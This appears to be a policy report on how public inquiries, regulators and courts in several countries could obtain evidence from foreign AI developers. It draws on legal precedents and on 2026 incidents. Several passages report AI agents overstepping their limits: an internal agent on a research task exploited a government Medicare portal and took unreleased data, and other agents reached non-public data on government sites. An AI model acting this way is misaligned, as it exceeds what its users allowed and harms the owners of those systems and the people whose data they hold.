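A Canadian commission of inquiry lost on this point in the same court in 1973. It was investigating a multi-million-dollar forestry and industrial project in Manitoba and wanted testimony from James Zeigler, who lived in Tiburon, California. Manitoba's chief justice signed the letter of request, and the court initially approved it. After Zeigler objected, the court withdrew the order and cancelled the summons (*In re Letters of Request to Examine Witnesses*, Wollenberg, 1973).

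The commissioners had argued that, like a court, they could summon witnesses and jail those who refused to testify. Judge Wollenberg replied that they lacked the decisive power to make binding decisions about the rights of the parties in a case. Congress had meant to help foreign bodies that adjudicate, including investigating magistrates, and he found no sign that it also meant to help bodies that investigate and report to a government. He noted that the commissioners had found no case in which an American court had helped a foreign commission of inquiry. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California, agreed with him in *In Re Letters of Request to Examine Witnesses* (1973).

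Wollenberg added in a footnote that, if the statute had given him the power, he would have let the summons stand on condition that Zeigler received reasonable payment for his time.

The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in New York, has refused requests from foreign officials with more power over individuals than a commissioner has. In *Letters Rogatory Issued by Director of Inspection of Government of India* (1967), the official was a tax inspector who could assess what people owed. In *Jose A. Fonseca v. W. Michael Blumenthal* (1980), it was a Colombian exchange-control official who wanted a suitcase of money. According to a practitioner's article in International Dispute Resolution News (2021), the court explained in *Fonseca* that Congress intended "tribunal" to have "an adjudicatory connotation".

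The commission's best hope would be *Intel v. AMD*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2004. The chip-maker AMD had complained to the European Commission that its rival Intel was breaking competition law. AMD then asked a federal court in California for documents that Intel had produced in a separate lawsuit. Intel objected that the European Commission was only investigating. The Supreme Court held that the European Commission was a tribunal for this purpose because it would decide the complaint at first instance and European courts could review its decision. No formal proceeding had to be under way, as long as a ruling was within reasonable contemplation.

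A royal commission could argue that *Intel* lets investigators use section 1782, and that its own findings might lead to a prosecution or a regulator's decision. But someone else would make that decision, and the commission's report would bind nobody. In *Intel*, the investigating body was also going to issue a binding ruling. The argument became harder in 2022, when the Supreme Court held in *ZF Automotive v. Luxshare*, a case about private arbitration, that section 1782 covers only governmental or intergovernmental bodies that adjudicate. A royal commission is governmental, but it does not adjudicate. Congress added words in 1996 to cover criminal investigations before anyone is charged, but those would not help a commission either.

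So the San Francisco company would very probably win. Even if the judge accepted that the commission was a "tribunal", the judge could still refuse the request after considering the factors listed in *Intel*. Most of those factors would favor the commission. The company would be outside the commission's own reach, and the commission would clearly want the evidence, since it would be the one asking. (AMD eventually got nothing in California, partly because the European Commission had made clear that it did not want the documents.) The company could object that the logs were too numerous or exposed trade secrets, but a judge could deal with that by narrowing the order or restricting who saw the logs.

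A lawsuit or criminal investigation in Australia could give the commission an indirect route to the evidence. Patients suing over the attack would have a case before a court, so they could apply under section 1782. The authorities in a criminal investigation could also apply. Some of the evidence might then reach the commission, if the American judge allowed it. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry got most of its foreign documents in much the same way.

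### Grenfell's missing witnesses

The cladding that did most to spread the fire at Grenfell Tower, in London, was made in a French factory by Arconic Architectural Products, part of an American group. In January 2018 the company's lawyers raised a 1968 French law that bans people from disclosing commercial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign judicial or administrative proceedings. Laws that forbid giving certain evidence to foreign authorities are known as blocking statutes. Breaking the French one is punishable by up to six months in prison, a fine or both, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024).

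The inquiry got the documents through the police, who were running a criminal investigation into the fire. In 2017 and 2019 the police obtained European Investigation Orders, a European Union instrument for gathering criminal evidence in another member state. They used these to collect documents from Arconic's offices and witness statements from its employees, and passed both to the inquiry. The police also put the inquiry's questions to witnesses.

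Testimony was harder to get. In November 2019 the inquiry said it wanted to hear from six current or former Arconic employees. The two who lived in Britain received section 21 notices and attended without a challenge. The inquiry also sent notices to the other four, three of whom lived in France and one in Germany, although the chair's legal advice was that he could not compel them.

British and French officials spent months looking for a solution. On 7 December 2020 the French embassy said that, in the French government's view, the inquiry did not appear to fall within the blocking statute, but that only French courts could decide and the government could not promise immunity. Richard Millett, counsel to the inquiry, said in the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Day 87* (2021) that he also thought the statute probably did not apply, because the inquiry was not a court and could not decide anyone's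 liability. That same lack of power to decide liability would probably defeat an inquiry's request in California.

The government and the inquiry also tried to embarrass the executives into giving evidence. Millett suggested that the public might take a "dim view" of a refusal and that Arconic would have considered its effect on the markets, according to BBC News' *Grenfell Tower inquiry*. Inside Housing reported that Lord Greenhalgh, a minister, told the executives on Twitter to "step up to the plate". In January 2021 the company's president, Claude Schmidt, dropped his conditions and agreed to give evidence by video link from France. The other three still refused. By then, the inquiry understood that all three had left Arconic, so they had less reason to care about its share price. An inquiry into an AI company could easily have the same problem with engineers who had changed jobs.

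Millett publicly presented the evidence he would have put to the absent witnesses. In *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 27*, Apps described the resulting revelations as the most explosive of the week. They included a 2007 warning about what would happen if a building with this type of panel caught fire and 60 to 70 people died.

The panel called Arconic's evidence "materially incomplete" and most regretted the absence of Claude Wehrle, who had led technical sales support. It still found that the documents allowed it to reach clear conclusions with high confidence.

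An inquiry can evidently do its work without foreign witnesses if it has their documents. But the Grenfell documents were obtained through a criminal investigation and a European legal instrument that Britain can no longer use and that never covered the United States. They were also mostly records that a careful reader can understand without help, such as emails and test reports. An inquiry that had an AI agent's logs but no engineer to explain them would be worse off.

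The United States has no general law like the French one, but its Stored Communications Act usually prevents communications providers from giving the contents of users' messages to foreign governments. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that relax this ban for investigations of serious crime, but a public inquiry would not qualify. How far the Act covers conversations with a chatbot is unsettled. If it does, a company that wanted to hand over a dangerous user's chats might need that user's consent or another exception.

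### Does pressure get enough?

Some people would say an inquiry hardly needs these powers, because a company that sells to the public and governments cannot risk looking as if it has something to hide. Two British cases involving American social media companies give mixed evidence for this view.

In 2018 a House of Commons committee repeatedly asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to give evidence about the misuse of users' data. He declined and sent other executives instead. In May the committee warned that it would issue a formal summons the next time he was in Britain. In November it met with lawmakers from eight other countries and put out an empty chair with his name on it. The committee's final report accused him of contempt towards Parliament, but he suffered no penalty.

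Zuckerberg had appeared that spring before the US Congress and leading members of the European Parliament. Congress had the power to summon him. The European Parliament lacked that power, but it helps write the laws for a market far larger than Britain's. He seems to have given priority to the bodies that could most affect his company.

The inquest into the death of Molly Russell had more success in getting evidence from foreign companies. Molly was a 14-year-old from London who took her own life in 2017 after viewing a lot of online material about depression, self-harm and suicide. In September 2022 two executives of American companies, Elizabeth Lagone of Meta (formerly Facebook) and Judson Hoffman of Pinterest, answered questions in person at a London coroner's court. Hoffman accepted that Pinterest had not been safe when Molly used it. Lagone defended much of the material that Molly had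 seen on Instagram, which Meta owns. The coroner concluded that online content had contributed to Molly's death "in a more than minimal way".

Both companies sent someone, perhaps because refusing to help a coroner investigate a child's death would have been very hard to defend in public. But the hearing came almost five years after Molly died, and her family had spent much of that time trying to get data from the companies. Parliament evidently did not want to rely on goodwill again. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can now demand information from online services to help a coroner investigating a child's death, and it can fine services that do not comply.

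Public pressure seems fairly good at getting a senior person to appear, but it is much worse at getting records, because outsiders cannot easily embarrass a company into releasing a document they do not know exists. When OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine the Hugging Face attack, it probably gained credit for openness while keeping its training methods out of the review. A commission without enforceable powers would face a similar difficulty, as Australia and Canada did when they sought answers from OpenAI in 2026. Pressure also fades as attention moves on, while a large inquiry can last for years.

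### Power that comes from the market

The European Union avoids much of this problem by imposing legal duties on companies that want to sell there. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. A foreign provider generally has to appoint a representative in the EU before offering a model there, so the Commission does not need to wait for an executive to visit the EU.

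The EU's AI Office can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Act also allows the Commission to seek access to a model, including its source code, and to appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A company with sales of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, compared with about A$200,000 for withholding a document from an Australian royal commission.

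The Commission can go further and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. The Commission is also building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These could eventually allow it to run a model without relying on the developer's machines, which METR and Redwood could not do.

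The European Commission sent its first requests for information under the EU AI Act in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use, and the Commission has not named the companies that received it. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links the figure of 30 to requests about safety and security. It adds that some of the companies were Chinese and that the requests do not imply a breach of the law.

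It is not entirely clear how binding these requests were. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". Under another part of the Act, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request and risks a fine only if its answer is misleading. For general-purpose models, the Act as adopted in 2024 also allows fines for failing to comply. Few companies would want to test the question in court, since the Commission can follow an inadequate answer with an evaluation of the model.

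These powers would still have left room for dispute over the Hugging Face attack. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission had no right to that model's training records. That argument would be harder to make about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

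The EU's method also works best for large markets. A developer might leave a small country rather than open its training records to a commission there, but leaving the EU would cost it far more.

Another country's inquiry could not simply use the evidence that the European Commission collects. The Commission gathers it to check whether companies obey the AI Act, and must protect their trade secrets and other confidential information. It may learn why a model failed and require the developer to fix it, while the families of people the model harmed never see the evidence.

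## What happened when Australia and Canada sought answers from OpenAI in 2026?

In 2026, Australia and Canada both needed information that only OpenAI held, and neither had a law like the EU's AI Act that would let it demand that information. One of the company's agents had broken into an Australian government website. In Canada, OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT user over violent conversations without telling the police, and eight months later she killed eight people. Between them, the two countries tried invitations, negotiation and a legal order, with quite different results.

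### The breach of the Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes figures on a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. An OpenAI agent broke into that site between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in California.

The agent's task was to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, then turned to the Medicare portal.

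| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 14 September | Cybersecurity staff start to test the claim and alert other technology executives | 87 |
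| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | 92 |
| By 24 September | The breach is public, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticises it at the United Nations | 97 |

Apparently nobody knew about the breach for almost eight weeks. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. The government took another nine days to get the news from a shared inbox to the prime minister's office. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays a BBC report, says the news went to the national cybersecurity centre and then to a minister before it reached Albanese.

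The wording of the email may have contributed to the slow start. OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an address for reporting flaws in government systems. OpenAI did explain that a model had used the flaw, but staff seem to have handled the email at first as an ordinary tip.

OpenAI had a better channel available. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in California in early September. By then OpenAI's security team had known of the breach for weeks. Any investigator would obviously ask whether Altman knew, and Albanese's later conversation with him did not settle that in public. According to Știrile ProTV, Altman conceded only that OpenAI had problems with its protocols.

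The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. According to OpenAI, it read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or login credentials, or that it had deleted data or kept a way to regain access.

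The agent also took Medicare statistics that the government had not released. They have since become public, according to the Associated Press report in Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. Albanese later described the direct consequences as minor.

That is probably right, but the reassurance about patients depends heavily on OpenAI. Services Australia independently confirmed the flaw, but this does not establish everything an intruder did with it three months earlier. The agency had not noticed the intrusion at the time. An independent investigator would want to compare the portal's server records with the agent's log, if both still existed.

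### Two committees and one executive

Two parliamentary committees were already examining AI when the news broke, though neither was set up to investigate the breach. A Senate inquiry led by the Greens was looking at the effects of AI and data centres on communities, industries, water and energy. On 20 August, Parliament had set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence with a wider remit, including jobs, copyright and national security, and told it to report by 30 November.

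The Senate inquiry wrote to Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking them to appear in Canberra on 1 October. Its chair, Sarah Hanson-Young, said that "this can't all be done behind closed doors" (Stan, 2026, *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*). Neither man attended. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the invitations had gone out late the previous week, and both companies blamed the short notice (*Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1*, 2026). Anthropic asked for another date.

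The senators could not realistically have forced Altman and Amodei to come. A Senate committee can summon witnesses, and under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 the Senate can jail a person for contempt for up to six months or fine a company up to A$25,000. But these powers, like a royal commission's, are of little use against someone who stays in California. The letters were also only requests, so the two men broke no order by refusing.

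OpenAI instead sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, to the joint committee's hearing in Sydney on 6 October. That committee had not asked for Altman. OpenAI had in effect chosen both the witness and the committee, though it said it would stay in touch with the senators about later hearings.

Kwon admitted that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told the affected organisations much sooner. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, and called the intrusion "not super-sophisticated".

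Kwon also gave the committee some idea of how widespread the incidents were. Information Age reported that OpenAI's agents had reached data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. The company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents, meaning agents that took actions their users did not intend. It was spending over US$500,000 a day on having its models search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. Kwon said OpenAI had found no further cybersecurity incidents involving Australian websites, but the search was unfinished.

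Committee members could question these claims but had no means of checking them. They also do not appear to have used their best opportunity, which was Kwon's presence in Sydney. While he was within Parliament's jurisdiction, the committee could have tried to order him to produce records, as a House of Commons committee did with the founder of Six4Three in 2018. Information Age's account of the hearing describes questions and answers but no demand for the agent's log or the internal record of 12 August. Kwon might have replied that he did not have them with him, but the committee would have learned even from a refusal which documents OpenAI most wanted to withhold.

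Anthropic's executives appeared by video link. Dave Orr, the company's head of safeguards, said Anthropic had looked for unauthorised contact between its models and Australian government systems and found none. He promised that the company would tell the authorities within days if it detected any. That deadline would run only from detection, and the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police had gone unnoticed for 72 days.

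Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reported that they also acknowledged that, for now, they decide whether to tell a government. Jo Briskey, the committee's chair, called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable", but OpenAI apparently had no duty in Australia to report it.

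### What the Australian government made public

The most detailed chronology came from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released them to Parliament on 23 November after a request from Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia. Many of the dates in the table above come from these messages, in which staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

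As in the Robodebt inquiry, messages written at the time showed who had known what, and when. But these messages came from Canberra, so they could show that an email sat unread for a day and a half but not why OpenAI had taken a month to write it. A royal commission would have had the same problem, though it could also have questioned the officials under oath and demanded more records than a single senator had thought to request.

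Government agencies made 18 recommendations in a separate "rapid review", and Albanese published and accepted them on 10 November. The review's title refers to the government's arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident, so OpenAI's conduct may not have been its main subject. The full report remains unpublished. Albanese suggested national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

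Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a report on weak points in government networks could help the next attacker. But it means Australians can read the agencies' recommendations and not the findings behind them. At the same press conference, Marles said the report makes clear that the country has "really good cybersecurity protections in place". Nobody outside the government can check that description against the text, and the agencies were reviewing a system they were part of.

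The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. HeadTopics is a news aggregator and so a weaker source than the others. If its account is accurate, then without a police case, a later inquiry could not obtain documents the way the Grenfell inquiry obtained its French ones.

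### The planned regulator and a new offence

The government plans to put its AI legislation to Parliament in 2027. A new AI safety regulator would be able to penalise companies that ignore mandatory safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to tell the government "rapidly" about incidents. The AI Safety Institute, part of the federal industry department, would carry out the checks. The government has not said how large the penalties would be or how quickly companies would have to report. According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties.

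For the Medicare breach, a strict reporting deadline would have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the intrusion. The more useful part of the plan may therefore be the duty to keep security controls in place throughout a model's development as well as after release. That duty would cover internal agents like the one that broke into the portal, whereas a developer could argue that the EU's rules exclude models it is still researching.

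The review also asked officials to consider a criminal "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop that harm. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials.

Such an offence would avoid a problem with intent. Under the federal Criminal Code, the basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only to a person who intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised. An agent is not a person, and OpenAI says that it did not intend the breach. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should ever be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, and when a reporter asked Albanese whether that was why OpenAI had not been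 charged, he did not answer directly.

Under the proposed offence, prosecutors could ask what the company had done to keep the agent within its task, without having to prove intent. They might first ask why an agent researching health spending was on the open internet without the usual safeguards. A broader criminal law would also give the police a clearer reason to investigate a future incident. However, the government has agreed only to consider the offence, which would be unlikely to apply to events in 2026.

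### The account OpenAI banned

The Canadian case involved a much graver harm, but AI's role in it was less certain. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and a teacher's aide at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to Global News' *Inquest into Tumbler Ridge shooting will go ahead, B.C. chief coroner says*.

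OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account in June 2025. She had described several scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, and some employees thought she intended to act on them. The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that multiple employees urged senior leaders to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but decided the conversations did not meet its threshold for a police report. She opened a second account, which the company discovered later.

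OpenAI contacted the police only after her name became public, according to CityNews' *Eby says OpenAI's Altman will apologize to Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026), a Canadian Press report. The public learned about the argument inside the company from the Journal. In Australia, OpenAI had at least reported the problem itself, though late.

Whether an AI model failed here is debatable. Software flagged the dangerous conversations, and people decided what to do about them. Marc Miller, a federal minister, called it "fundamentally a human error". But ChatGPT also took part in the conversations, and its replies might have encouraged her, discouraged her or made no difference. Nobody can tell which without the transcripts, and even those might not be enough. Other institutions may also have failed her victims. The province's premier, David Eby, acknowledged serious questions about mental health care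 and about how she got her guns.

### What ministers and negotiators obtained

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, told reporters that he had "summoned" OpenAI, although a minister has no legal power to order a company in California to attend a meeting. An early meeting disappointed him. He spoke to Altman by video on 4 March, and Eby and the mayor of Tumbler Ridge did the same the next day.

OpenAI agreed to create a direct point of contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), steer users in distress towards local services, give the government a report on its new systems for spotting dangerous users, and apply its new standards to cases it had already flagged. BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* adds that the company would bring Canadian mental health and legal experts into the office that decides whether to inform the police.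 Altman also agreed to apologise to the town, and later did.

These changes came within weeks, much faster than any inquiry could have recommended them, and some may prevent deaths. But they gave the government very little information about what had happened in June 2025. OpenAI said that under its new rules it would have reported Van Rootselaar to the police. An outsider would need the old rules, the new rules and her conversations to test that claim. Solomon wanted to know how the company decided that a threat was imminent, according to Castanet's *Should OpenAI apologize to Tumbler Ridge residents* (2026).

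The responsible minister was still seeking answers in late April. Earlier that month he had said that the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal research body, had gained access to all of OpenAI's safety protocols. On 30 April he said the process was unfinished and the institute was still working out "exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI". Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* reported that part of the negotiation concerned sensitive information about algorithms. Eleven weeks after the shooting, the minister still described the company's threshold as a "black box".

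OpenAI may have had good reasons to be careful. Anyone who knew exactly which words lead to a police report could avoid them, and a government institute might leak the information. But Solomon also said the government had to see the information before it could regulate. Because the government tied its decisions to a negotiation, the company gained influence over when Canada would be ready to legislate, whether or not OpenAI meant to cause a delay.

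Eby said it was unacceptable for companies to decide for themselves whether to report a dangerous user, and that he would press the federal government to change this. In April, however, Canada's federal government had not yet decided whether its promised online harms bill would cover chatbots. Eight months after Eby's statement, Australian ministers announced a similar conclusion about dangerous agents.

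### An inquest instead of an inquiry

On 3 March British Columbia's chief coroner, Dr Jatinder Baidwan, announced an inquest into the deaths. A jury of five to seven people would hear the evidence in public and make recommendations. Conservative politicians had asked for a full public inquiry, which they thought would uncover more. Baidwan replied that an inquest could be as broad as anyone wanted and examine events from years before the shooting, according to Western Standard's *BC chief coroner announces independent inquest into Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

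He may be right about the scope. His office also said the inquest would consider the role of AI. But its value on that subject depends on what OpenAI gives it. In March the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, could say only that she hoped the company would take part. When asked whether the ChatGPT transcripts would become public, Baidwan made no specific promise about them but said all evidence presented at the inquest would be open.

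The police may be the inquest's best source, as they were for the Grenfell inquiry. Baidwan said the inquest would draw on their findings, and detectives investigating eight killings have a stronger claim to a suspect's conversations than a coroner does. But the police would have less reason to collect records of OpenAI's internal debate about whether to call them.

When he announced the inquest, Baidwan had no start date and no estimate of how long it would take. No public record shows that hearings had begun by the end of November.

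### The privacy commissioner's order

British Columbia's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner, an independent watchdog, is the only Canadian body known to have ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the shooting. In February it asked the company about its policies and practices and its products' "specific interactions" with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

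The commissioner's questions address the model's behaviour more directly than anything the ministers obtained. The office wants to know how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies, including what Van Rootselaar uploaded or typed, and whether that use was appropriate given "the potential for responses to influence behaviour". To answer, investigators would have to read the conversations, which is unusual work for a privacy regulator. The investigation covers some of the most important matters, such as the decision not to call the police, only where they overlap with the company's policies on personal information.

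OpenAI's grounds for the challenge are not public, and the company did not immediately respond to The Canadian Press's request for comment. It might be arguing that the order is too broad, covers confidential legal advice or exceeds the commissioner's powers. By September it also faced dozens of lawsuits over the shooting, and would have had reason to worry that the plaintiffs might obtain documents it gave to a regulator.

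If OpenAI is arguing that provincial law does not apply to a Californian company, a December 2024 ruling by the same court counts against it. The court upheld the commissioner's order against Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no office in the province. In May 2023 the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial ones, including British Columbia's, also began a joint investigation into the data behind early versions of ChatGPT. Mondaq's *Canadian Privacy Regulators Publish Findings And Guidance On OpenAI Privacy Compliance* explains that their findings, published on 6 May 2026, rejected the idea that OpenAI was outside their jurisdiction.

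OpenAI behaved quite differently in the Canadian privacy investigation. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that regulators found the company had broken Canadian privacy laws, but that the federal commissioner described it as open and responsive, and that it agreed to a list of changes with deadlines of three and six months. That investigation concerned how OpenAI had gathered training data for models it had since retired. OpenAI had much more at risk when it was asked for a killer's conversations while families were already preparing to sue. A company's cooperation with one investigator may therefore not predict how it will treat the next.

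The commissioner's office announced the court challenge on 27 October, and OIPC's *Newsroom* listed no ruling in the next four weeks. Under British Columbia's privacy statute, a company that applies for review in time can generally wait for the court's decision before obeying an order. A company that defies an order can be fined at most C$100,000. More than nine months after the first request, the commissioner had a legal order but apparently not the disputed documents.

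### Suing in California

Seven of the victims' families instead sued OpenAI where it is based, filing in the federal court for northern California in April (Sagan, *Tumbler Ridge victims' families sue OpenAI*, 2026). Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits in early September. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

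On 21 September the province itself sued OpenAI in California, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It accuses OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, and wants the company to pay for a new school, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. These are allegations, and the claim about the telephone call is especially hard to prove, because the police would have had to act on a report, find enough to justify stepping in, and still be keeping the shooter from guns eight months later.

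British Columbia may learn more by suing OpenAI than it could have learned through its own commission of inquiry. If the case goes ahead, American procedure will let the province's lawyers demand internal messages and question employees under oath before any trial. A foreign commission would probably fail if it asked a Californian court for OpenAI's documents, because it does not decide anyone's legal rights. However, a settlement could end the lawsuit before the public saw much of the evidence.

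OpenAI has asked the American court to send the families' cases to Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarises the company's argument that the police officers, mental health workers, school officials and much of the evidence about what caused the shooting are in British Columbia, where a Californian court cannot compel anyone to testify. This is a serious point, because a full account of the shooting would need those witnesses as much as it would need OpenAI's staff.

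But by late October the company was also contesting a British Columbian order for its documents. It is entitled to do both, and the two positions do not strictly conflict. Still, if both arguments succeeded, the families would have to pursue their claims in a country whose privacy commissioner had failed to get the company's records.

### What each approach produced

| Approach | What it produced | What remained out of reach |
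|---|---|---|
| Invitation to Australia's Parliament | A senior executive, admissions that OpenAI had responded badly, and some figures | Altman and Amodei on 1 October, and any way to check the answers |
| A senator's request to the Australian government | Almost 100 pages of emails and texts | Records of decisions inside OpenAI |
| Canadian ministers' meetings with Altman | An apology and promises of new safeguards | The reasoning behind the decision of June 2025 |
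| The Canadian AI Safety Institute's negotiation | By 30 April, talks about what it would receive | A right to anything OpenAI chose not to share |
| The British Columbia commissioner's order | A court challenge, with no known ruling by late November | The disputed documents |

Invitations quickly produced useful results. They led to public admissions that Australia's government could cite when it announced its new rules, and to changes in how OpenAI deals with the Canadian police. OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate because ministers in both countries were considering new laws. It could meet most of their requests with promises and apologies, which are easier to give than documents and less useful to a plaintiff's lawyer.

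The legal order has so far produced the least of the five, but it is the only one that could eventually oblige OpenAI to hand over its own records. It has produced little partly because it came late. The commissioner's office waited about four months after its first request before opening an investigation, and about three more before making an order. A royal commission that could compel documents from its first day could have started the court fight in the spring, though it would probably still have had to fight, and over a wider range of documents.

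Independent confirmation was scarce in both countries. Services Australia verified the flaw in its portal, and the government's files established its side of the timeline. The public relies on OpenAI's account of the agent's instructions, the finding about patient records and the number of other Australian sites affected. In Canada, journalists uncovered the dispute over whether to call the police, but the claim that OpenAI's new rules would have caught Van Rootselaar comes from the company itself.

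None of these claims is implausible, and OpenAI had little reason to invent the several that embarrassed it. The more reassuring claims deserve more suspicion. OpenAI found that no patient records were touched, but it ran that review itself, and it had failed to notice the agent for nearly eight weeks. To check the finding, Australia would need the agent's log and someone able to read it.

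## Could commissioners and their staff understand the technical evidence?

Judges and senior lawyers lead most public inquiries, and few of them could follow an AI agent's log without help. But inquiries have investigated oil wells and accounting systems that few judges or lawyers could have designed or debugged. Three past inquiries into technology that private companies built or ran give some idea of how much outsiders can learn and what they struggle to understand.

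### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, and killed 167 people. The operator was Occidental Petroleum (Caledonia), as Vielvoye (1990) reported, and its parent company was American. A week later, the British government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry.

According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, a chemical engineering journal, little physical evidence remained for Cullen to examine, and none of the platform's senior managers had survived. Cullen could completely rule out only a few of the many possible causes people suggested. The energy secretary later told Parliament that the loss of so much evidence had made the investigation exceptionally difficult (Hansard, 1990).

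The inquiry sat for 180 days. Expert assessors advised Cullen, and he heard from most of the survivors. Experts also released gas inside a scale model of part of the platform in a wind tunnel, to see which leak would have set off the alarms in the order a control-room operator remembered. Cullen concluded that the first leak probably came from pipework serving a pump that the night shift had restarted. The day shift had removed the pump's safety valve for maintenance, and the night shift didn't know because the platform's written permit system had failed. He blamed Occidental's training and safety procedures, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported.

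The best known of Cullen's 106 recommendations was the "safety case", a detailed written argument in which an operator must show the regulator that it has identified and controlled the major hazards of its installation. Regulations put the idea into law in 1992, according to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

A safety case would also help a later inquiry that lacked expertise, because the company, which knows the most about the system, would have to explain it before anything went wrong. If OpenAI had been required to file one for its cyber tests, it would have had to state in advance why the agents could not leave their closed environment. An inquiry could then have started from that statement and asked which part was wrong.

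### Deepwater Horizon

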